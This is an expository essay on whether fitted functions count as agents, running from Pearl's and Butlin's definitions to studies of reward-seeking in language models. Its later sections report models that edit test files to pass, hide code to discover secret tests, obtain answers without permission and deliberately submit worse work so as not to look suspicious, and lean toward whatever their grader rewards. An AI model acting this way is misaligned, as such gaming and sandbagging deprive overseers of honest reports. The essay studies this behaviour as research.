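The success of deep learning also revived the fitted-function description, this time among researchers who thought their colleagues were too excited about it. Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, set out a version of the description in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). Suppose a program has to find the dogs and hats in a photograph. In what Darwiche called the model-based approach, the program represents knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons with it. In the function-based approach, researchers fit a function from pixels to labels, and the program does not reason.

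Darwiche accepted that functions had worked surprisingly well, and that any behaviour, intelligent or not, has a function that describes it. But he doubted that the functions for many tasks were small enough to compute, or that researchers had enough data to learn them. He also thought that a function leaves out something a model contains. For example, if blowing into a balloon raises a lever resting on top of it, a curve fitted to measurements will predict the lever's height from the amount of air, but not what happens if someone pinches the balloon.

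In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) gave this complaint a mathematical form. He divided questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association, $P(y \mid x)$, concerns what we can learn about $y$ from seeing $x$. Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, concerns what happens to $y$ if somebody sets $x$. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if things had been different. Data from one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

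One of Pearl's examples is a shop deciding whether to raise a price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the shop's days are busy and half are quiet, with the same number of visitors on each. The shop charges the high price on 80% of busy days and 20% of quiet ones. On busy days 50% of visitors buy at the high price and 60% at the low price, and on quiet days 20% and 30% do. A regression on price alone will find that 44% buy at the high price and only 36% at the low one, because the shop mostly charges more when people are keen to buy. The regression predicts correctly from past records, but it is a poor guide to what to charge, because 35% would buy if the shop always charged the high price and 45% would if it always charged the low one.

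Pearl placed deep learning at the level of association, next to textbook curve fitting, and wrote that a system stays at that level whatever its objective, as long as it only optimises some property of the observed data. This objection is stronger against a classifier than against the Atari program, because Pearl agreed that one can answer questions about intervention by experiment, and the Atari program experiments all the time, sometimes with random actions. If the shop set its price by tossing a coin, plain regression would find the right figures of 35% and 45%. The objection does apply to changes the program has never tried, such as a new rule in the game.

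In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl says that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting", but also that he is very impressed, because nobody expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He also predicts that robots will have free will, and discusses how we might recognise one that is capable of evil. Although Pearl is the best-known critic of curve fitting, he evidently thought it made sense to talk about what machines want.

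Darwiche came closer to using the description to calm people down. He wrote that a stranger on a plane would probably be satisfied to hear that AI had got better at fitting functions, but might start worrying about Skynet if told that researchers had a new theory of the mind. His reason was that current systems fell far short of intelligence, not that a function can't have a goal, and he added that even limited AI could lead to autonomous systems that pose risks.

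Both men were writing about what these systems understand, but a system can understand a great deal without pursuing anything. Pearl describes an inference engine that takes in data, assumptions and a question about causes, and returns an answer but does not act on it. In contrast, the policy that Ernst and colleagues trained had no model of how a bicycle works, yet it reliably kept the bicycle upright.

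### A history of learning from consequences

Sutton and Barto's broad use of "agent" does not help determine whether a system pursues outcomes. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed several stricter definitions.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, defended the common habit of calling reinforcement learning systems agents but not supervised ones. He started from a theory by Fred Dretske. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske thought this was enough to make the pecking an action.

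Butlin objected that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, also meets this condition. Some pattern inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. But AlexNet pursues no goal. According to Butlin, it lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it helps the system do well later, for instance by leading to a state where more reward is available. An agent must have learned its outputs through a process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that tends to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

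The Atari program meets Butlin's test because its training rule passes credit back to an action that scores no points itself but leads to a screen where points are easy to get. AlexNet fails because its training compares each output with one correct label, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Yahoo's LinUCB would probably fail too, because Butlin excludes most bandit systems. These systems learn which action brings the most reward, but not how to use one action to set up the next.

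A policy frozen after training is still an agent on this view, because the right kind of learning explains its outputs. But suppose somebody records every move the frozen policy would make and trains a second network to copy them by supervised learning. Butlin accepts the awkward consequence that the copy isn't an agent, even though it makes the same moves, because its training was never sensitive to what the moves achieved. This seems right if we want to explain where the moves came from, but the distinction is not much use to somebody who has to play against the copy.

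### Weighing two explanations

In Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, history plays no part. Their definition builds on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we can explain a system either mechanically or by treating it as rational and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues call a system described by its input-output rule a device, and one described by the quantity it optimises an agent. They then use Bayes' rule to compare the two descriptions. If both start out equally likely, the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour, is

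$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is modelled as a device, it reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four directions, there are 24 such situations and $4^{24}$, or roughly $10^{14}$, deterministic devices. If it is modelled as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it usually takes a shortest path. The calculation averages over all the devices and all the goals, and allows for occasional mistakes.

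When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did, so the probability of agency was 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description did. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. That path had more mistakes, but the balloon was hard to reach, and no simple set of reactions would lead there.

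A triangle that turned right at every wall was classified as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls. A thermostat is harder to classify, because the device description, "if it's colder than the setting, turn on the heat", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, even without any look-ahead, is simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

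The result depends only on behaviour, so the supervised copy of a policy gets the same result as the original. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective, because it depends on what the observer already knows and which descriptions the observer finds simple.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that a system can behave perfectly by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, and someone who looked only at what it does might conclude that it wanted to. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to it. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.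 The can-collecting robot and the cheque reader differed in this way.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

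If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. The chances for left and right would swap if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice got so bad that the mouse usually slipped. A mouse that had time to learn about either change would head left.

A further experiment identifies the mouse's goal. The experimenters make the cheese equally easy to get from any square, so that position no longer matters. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which means that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues used Pearl's mathematics of intervention to turn this procedure into algorithms that identify, from the results of such experiments, which variables are decisions and which are the aims behind them. They cited Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources as a reason for wanting a formal theory of agents.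 Most of them worked at DeepMind, so by 2022 people at a leading company were treating that argument as grounds for technical research.

Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues say, a frozen policy is generally not an agent by itself, but the policy together with its training process is. If someone changed Go so that the player with less territory won, a frozen Go policy would keep trying to surround territory, but retraining it under the new rule would produce different moves. Similarly, if a thermostat's heater were changed to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get most of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

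One of their examples is close to the main worry about fitted functions. Some reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts the reward for each action and learns by reducing its squared error, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. The system as a whole plainly tries to get reward, but an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would miss this, because the critic's only goal is accurate prediction. The analyst can avoid the mistake by treating both parts as agents, or the whole system as one agent.

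Their method also exposed a problem in an earlier proposal by one of them, Tom Everitt, and his colleagues. The proposal was to make recommenders safer by rewarding them for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change anybody's opinions. But if engineers build that model from records of past users, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. Under the 2022 definition, the recommender could then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Everitt and his colleagues were experts on agents and incentives, so the fitted-function view can hardly explain why they missed this.

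### A spam filter, a thermostat and a Go player

Applying the three definitions to the same systems shows how much the definitions differ. The Go policy here is AlphaGo's network trained by reinforcement learning, with its weights frozen and no look-ahead search. The copy is a network trained by supervised learning to reproduce the Go policy's moves.

| | Spam filter | Thermostat | Go policy | Copy of the Go policy |
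|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Orseau and colleagues | Probably a device | Close to a tie | Agent | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues, system alone | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues, with the process that made it | Depends on the variables | Agent | Agent | Depends on where the process begins |

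Butlin names spam filters among the systems that don't seem to be agents. The other entries for the filter have to be inferred, because neither of the other papers discusses one. Under Orseau and colleagues' definition, the filter might not count as an agent, because a full statement of its goal might be about as long as a list of its thousands of weights. "It wants to win" is a short description of a Go program because a few lines of rules settle who has won, but no short rule settles what counts as spam. An observer who already knows spam when they see it could fairly disagree, since for them "it wants to catch spam" may be description enough.

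The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what the analyst includes in the model. If the model contains only the filter's labels and what happens to the email afterwards, the filter fails the test for the same reason as the cheque reader. Retraining it on the same labelled messages gives the same filter, whatever the email program does with spam. The model can also include the training loss. If engineers change the loss to penalise blocking a real message ten times as much as letting spam through, retraining gives a filter that blocks fewer messages. In this larger model, the filter and its training are an agent whose aim is a low loss, by the reasoning that makes the critic an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or an aim depends on the choice of variables.

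The copy of the Go policy raises a similar difficulty. Retraining it on the same recorded moves produces the same copy, even if the rules of Go change. But if the process also includes training the policy that supplied the moves, changing the rules changes those moves and therefore the copy.

The definitions conflict partly because they address different questions. Butlin's explains why a system produces its outputs, and applying it requires knowing how the system learned. Orseau and colleagues' method needs only a record of behaviour, which may be all that an outsider has. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is probably the most useful of the three for a company that suspects its click predictor is steering users, because a record of recommendations couldn't have distinguished the one-step predictor from the planner when both showed article B.

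### Whether "agent" becomes too cheap

Under all of these definitions, an agent can be a fitted function, as the can-collecting robot's policy was. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, says the key difference between supervised and reinforcement learning is how training sets the function's adjustable numbers. AlphaGo's two policy networks illustrate this well, because they have the same structure and started from the same weights. Both are functions that turn a board position into probabilities over moves, and calling one of them an agent is a claim about why it gives those probabilities and not others.

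The obvious objection is that agency of this kind requires very little. If a thermostat can be an agent, and even a regression can when we count its training, the word no longer distinguishes anything interesting. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency", concedes that AI researchers' conditions for agency are much looser than those for human agency.

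Orseau and colleagues ran into this problem in their mathematics. They considered scoring each description by its length, with a penalty for devices that take a long time to compute. That penalty doesn't apply to an agent's planning, so if every device can also be written as an agent, everything may start to look like one. They suggested doubling the penalty for a goal's length, by giving a goal of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. The weight of a 10-bit goal then falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. The correction is somewhat arbitrary, but some penalty for complicated goals is necessary, because without one anybody could explain a falling stone as an agent whose goal is to follow exactly the path it follows.

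Under these definitions, the word "agent" still excludes some things. We could in principle say that a stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola, and Newton's laws predict its path more simply. Butlin's definition excludes every classifier, and under Kenton and colleagues' definition the rock in the pipe is not an agent.

A system can be an agent without being dangerous. A Go policy that counts as an agent under two of the three definitions still aims only to win at Go, and it has no way to acquire resources or resist being switched off. Kenton and colleagues contrast their minimal notion of agency with a much stronger one from Richard Ngo, which includes self-awareness, planning and flexibility. Someone who thinks a system is dangerous therefore has to say what it aims at, how much of the world that aim covers, and how well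 the system copes when circumstances change.

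## Language models as predictors and as agents, 2020 to 2026

Language models are hard to classify with any of these tests because developers train the same network first to predict text and then to complete tasks. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's policy network in the same two stages, but that network could only play Go. People now give language models jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. The models work as agents in the ordinary sense, taking one action after another and adjusting to the results. But finishing a long job doesn't show whether a model also has a learned aim, meaning an outcome that would predict what it does when circumstances change.

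### Fitting a function to text

Training starts with pretraining, which is supervised learning on an enormous scale. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it fitted 175 billion adjustable numbers to text that came mostly from the web. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the input is everything before it in the passage and the correct answer is the token itself, so nobody has to label anything. The loss for a passage of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ is

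$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss on the token is 1.39, and if it was 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

The i.i.d. assumption describes this stage fairly well. Tokens in the same passage depend on one another, but developers draw the passages more or less at random from a fixed collection. The model's predictions don't affect the passage either. If the model expected "dog" and the author wrote "cat", training carries on from "cat". (There is a slow loop between generations of models, because the web now contains a lot of text that earlier models wrote.)

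The assumption fails as soon as somebody uses the model to write. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the model again, so each output becomes part of the next input. This happens even before any training with rewards. One odd token can lead to a passage unlike anything in the training data, where further odd tokens are more likely. A steering network that learned by copying a human driver has the same problem. In both cases, though, training never favoured a choice for what it would lead to.

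A pretrained model can still produce behaviour that looks goal-directed, because the people who wrote its training text had goals. If the text so far records a strong player's chess game, the best prediction of the next move is usually a good move. Orseau and colleagues' test, which needs only a record of behaviour, might well classify such a model as an agent while it continues the game. Butlin's test would not classify it as one, for the same reason it excludes the supervised copy of the Go policy.

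### Rewarding answers and finished tasks

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers to people's requests. This uses the same loss on different text. The bigger change comes with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts which one people will prefer. That step is classification. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training raises

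$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the whole answer, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

The policy that maximises this quantity has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

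Suppose a request has only two possible answers, a curt one that scores 0 and a helpful one that scores 1, and the old model gives the helpful one 10% of the time. Training raises that share to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. The trained model is partly a predictor of text and partly a maximiser of reward, and developers set the mixture by choosing $\beta$. An answer that has zero probability under the old model still has zero probability after training, however high its score.

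At this stage the i.i.d. assumption fails in training as well as in use, because the model now learns from text it wrote itself. The requests still come from a fixed collection, and one answer doesn't affect the next request, so this is a bandit problem if a whole answer counts as one action, like choosing an article for Yahoo's front page. But an answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and each one changes the input for the next. A token that starts a good line of reasoning gets credit for a score given only at the end of the answer.

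More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies one way in which this differs from fitting examples. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning increasingly contains non-standard and apparently nonsensical phrases. Koller proves that training on verifiable rewards permits this drift to continue without limit, while supervised training on examples does not. Examples tie the model to their wording, whereas a correct answer earns the same reward whatever words came before it. In the experiments, drift arose on new kinds of reasoning task, where the behaviour that earned the reward could not be drawn out of the original model.

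A small experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how reward changes a decision that a model first learned by imitation. In a simple game, an agent usually does best with a key, but sometimes the evidence favours switching to a hammer. Models trained only on a corpus of recorded games mixed the two choices in much the same way as the corpus. In all six combinations of settings that the researchers tried, reward training moved decisions where habit and evidence conflicted towards the better choice, even though most winning games involved the key. When switches made up 1 in 23 of the decisions in the corpus, models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of sampled games, and reward training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were too rare in the corpus, reward training instead strengthened the habit of choosing the key.

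The imitation stage limits what the agent can learn from reward, but it doesn't determine which of the available behaviours will prevail. After reward training, the agent picks up the hammer because doing so wins games, and no longer because hammers appear often in the corpus.

### A model in a loop with tools

Engineers turn a model into what companies now sell as an agent by putting it inside another program. That program reads the model's output, runs any command it contains, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. If the model deletes a file at one step, the file is missing at the next. The model is now in the same situation as the can-collecting robot, but with far more possible states. The i.i.d. assumption applies at most to the choice of tasks, which may come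 from a fixed list.

Developers also train models inside such loops and reward them for finished tasks. A model may then learn to write a test before changing a program because the test makes success more likely, even though writing it brings no reward in itself. This is sensitivity to instrumental value, so a model trained this way would meet Butlin's condition for agency.

A frozen Go policy fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it can't respond to a change in the rules. But if somebody tells a capable language model that a command now does something different, it will use the command differently from then on, even though its weights are also frozen. Because it adapts to a change in what its actions do, the model is more of an agent by their definition than the Go policy, at least for changes that it can read about or discover as it works.

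### Arguments over what a language model is

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that we shouldn't think of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They called the models cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, it makes little sense to attribute wants or plans to a model, just as it makes little sense to attribute them to a library or a printing press, and the important questions are how such technologies redistribute knowledge and power.

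The view of language models as a social technology, like a bureaucracy, describes pretraining well, because everything the model learns there comes from what people wrote down. It is less complete for a model that has spent months being rewarded for working code, because the reward depends on whether the code runs, which the model can't copy from anyone. The comparison with bureaucracies can also support treating models as agents, since a company is a social technology too, and the easiest way to predict what it will do is often to assume that it is after profit.

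Sutton reached a similar conclusion about pretrained models from nearly the opposite direction, because he thinks the field should study agents. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that having a goal is essential to intelligence and that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal, because it doesn't change the world. The model predicts text without influencing it. He is in effect objecting to the i.i.d. set-up, and he is right about pretraining.

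Whether the objection applies to today's models depends on the later stages of training. Sutton told Mitchell that reinforcement learning is "learning from experience by trial and error to achieve a goal", and developers now train language models extensively this way. In the same interview, he also complained that deep networks find internal representations that fit their training set but aren't good for further learning. When trained on new data, they tend to lose what they learned earlier. This is a fair criticism of models whose weights stay fixed while they work, but it concerns how well they learn, and a system can pursue an outcome even if it learns badly.

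Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, defends the fitted-function view to readers who worry about AI. The "function approximators" in the title are neural networks. Davis renames everything in this style to avoid the associations of the usual terms, calling reinforcement learning "success-antecedent computation boosting". Davis thinks "training" suggests taming a wild animal that may turn on its owner, while the textbooks describe fitting curves to data.

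The essay's main target is a well-known argument that training on a loss function doesn't put that loss function inside the model as its goal. Davis agrees but doesn't see why anyone would have expected otherwise, since a line fitted by least squares doesn't contain its loss function either. Davis adds that it makes no sense to discuss what a loss function implies without specifying the data.

Davis did not mean this argument to show that the technology is safe. Davis accepted that a fitted function could implement an agent, but thought it more likely that someone would deliberately build an agent with fitted functions as components, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. In one of the essay's examples, a system repeatedly improves its estimate of how each action affects a bank balance. If its search finds that fraud raises the balance, the estimate will lead it to commit more fraud. This can happen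 without a hidden agent, because the function generalises as expected and the designers chose the wrong function.

Companies have since built agents on purpose, much as Davis guessed. Davis also advised anyone surprised by a network to look more closely at the training data, but this is harder when the model produces the data itself. A language model's components are also less separate than AlphaGo's were. The same weights predict text, form plans and choose actions, so an aim could develop in the part that an engineer thinks of as the function.

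Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) accept that capable agents are dangerous and propose building what they call a Scientist AI instead. One part would form theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. A pretrained model learns to imitate the sentences people write on the web, whereas a Scientist AI would treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as evidence to explain. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

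This is a more careful version of Karnofsky's tool AI, and Branwen's economic objection still applies, because customers will pay for systems that act. It also has a technical problem. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, learners with a pure prediction loss came to influence their own inputs because the tuning procedure kept whichever learners did best. A company that wants a predictor not optimized for its effects therefore has to check both the loss and how it selects among versions.

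Everyone in this dispute can accept that a language model is a fitted function and that engineers can make it act. They disagree about whether the resulting system's aims, if it has any, come from its users and builders or from its training. Researchers can measure some of what is in dispute.

### How much of their ability models use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal that somebody has given it. They wanted to separate this from how well the model performs, since a weak model may do its best and a strong one may slack off. Their measure is

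$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{return from random choices}}{\text{return with full use of the model's abilities} - \text{return from random choices}}$$

with each return averaged over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it might as well have acted at random.

One of the tasks was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it any number of times, but each reading was off by about 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by only 0.2 cm. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers tested it on measuring alone. They then simulated how high its towers would be if it measured as carefully during the full task.

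With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but actually averages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are shorter.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, meaning full use of their abilities toward the goal, usually because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0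 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task, and a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to produce full goal-directedness.

These models are old now, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small job than on the same job inside a larger one. More importantly for the dispute, it covers only goals given in the prompt. A low score could mean that a model has weak goals, or that earlier training taught it to keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues, citing Farrell and his co-authors, left open the possibility that language models aren't best understood as agents.

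### What a model believes about its grader

The study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to measuring aims that nobody put in the prompt. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model whose aim is to help its users and one whose aim is a high grade will act alike whenever the grader rewards help, so the researchers had to create situations in which the two would act differently.

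The researchers used about 4,600 invented documents for each version of a belief, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one comparison, one copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. The researchers taught the preferences through documents rather than stating them in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. They also always gave a second party the opposite preference. Otherwise, a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and follow the preference for the users' sake.

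The researchers applied this to four versions of o3 from successive points in one training run. They used three harmless matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law. This required training 36 copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader in every pairing that included it, while the other pairings changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

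The experiment on broken promises used the same design but tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The late version's rates of 87% and 9% differ by about 4.2 in log-odds, a scale that doesn't flatten out near 0% and 100%. The early version's rates differ by about 0.7. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so being told that the grader rewards finished tasks changed little, perhaps because the model already behaved as if that were true. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

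To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each copy had been trained to please. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers then examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded only for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Belief about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choice of coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

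This resembles Kenton and colleagues' mouse experiment, with beliefs about the grader in place of the cheese's position. The models acted on the grader's preferences even though the documents never showed a model doing so, which is evidence of a learned aim in the sense relevant to the dispute.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on millions of words of invented documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked for.

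### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Nobody at OpenAI rewarded o3 for thinking about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how a trait can spread without being rewarded, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait $z$ after one round of selection:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

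where $w$ is success. Suppose that a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and that the others succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate is 0.51 and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.051 = 0.009, so if each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success, the trait rises by 0.009/0.51, or about 1.8 percentage points. After 13 such rounds, more than half of all attempts have it. In a toy model where reward depended only on the quality of an action, the researchers found that traits correlated with quality rose and traits that went with poor quality fell. A trait that never appears can do neither.

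*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, explains why variety might matter. The model sorts attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills, which are habits that work in one kind of task. Each approach improves with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

With 1,000 practice rounds, a local habit gets all 1,000 if training covers a single task, but only 10 if the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks. If reasoning about reward is equally useful on every task, and a fifth of what it gains on one task carries over to each of the others, then the varied training gives it the equivalent of 10 + 0.2 × 990 = 208 rounds on each task. Variety therefore gives the general strategy a large advantage with the same amount of computing. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still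 take over if the training was varied enough. The number of environments required rose as a power of its initial rarity.

This assumes that reasoning about reward gives some advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do, and these assumptions may be false. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another suggested that reasoning about reward might be parasitic on local skill, in which case a model would do better to put its effort into the skill.

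Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for testing arguments about how traits spread. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if the hypothesis is right, the effect on a particular model would depend on how often reward-seeking appears at the start of training and how much it helps, and researchers would have to measure both in that model's own training.

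The hypothesis is awkward for developers because varied training is also the obvious remedy for a failure like CoinRun's. Putting the coin in different places made "go right" an unreliable strategy, but doing what the grader rewards works wherever the coin is.

### Whether the aims are stable

Models now pursue high scores outside experiments as well. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to discover the contents of a secret set of tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

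A stable aim would have to show up across many situations, so this behaviour doesn't establish one, though it is natural to describe it with goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the misbehaviour of current models "still somewhat incoherent", but argues that it increasingly fits a family of motives centred on doing well in training and tests. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The same model might try to satisfy the user in conversation and reason about graders when it writes code.

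*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar mixture even for goals that researchers had assigned. The agent performed well when its task was transformed without becoming harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant features of the environment that looked like goals could distract it. This doesn't rule out an aim, since a person who sets out to buy milk may also get distracted by a bakery, but it makes the aim a less reliable guide to what the agent will do.

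Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the available vocabulary is part of the problem and would like terms that better match how training works. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its behavior, perhaps only in certain contexts. Training can strengthen or weaken it. A model could have a strong grader-pleasing pattern in programming tasks and hardly any in conversation, and we could describe this without deciding whether the whole model "wants" reward.

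Most recently, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, using the method of Højmark and colleagues. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Reward training may have to be longer or more varied than Olmo's to produce reward-seeking, o3's run may have been unusual, or the invented documents may not have changed what Olmo believed in a way that affected its work. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the documents right. vigji has published the code, the documents and every test output, so other researchers can look for the cause, which they can't do with the unreleased versions of o3.
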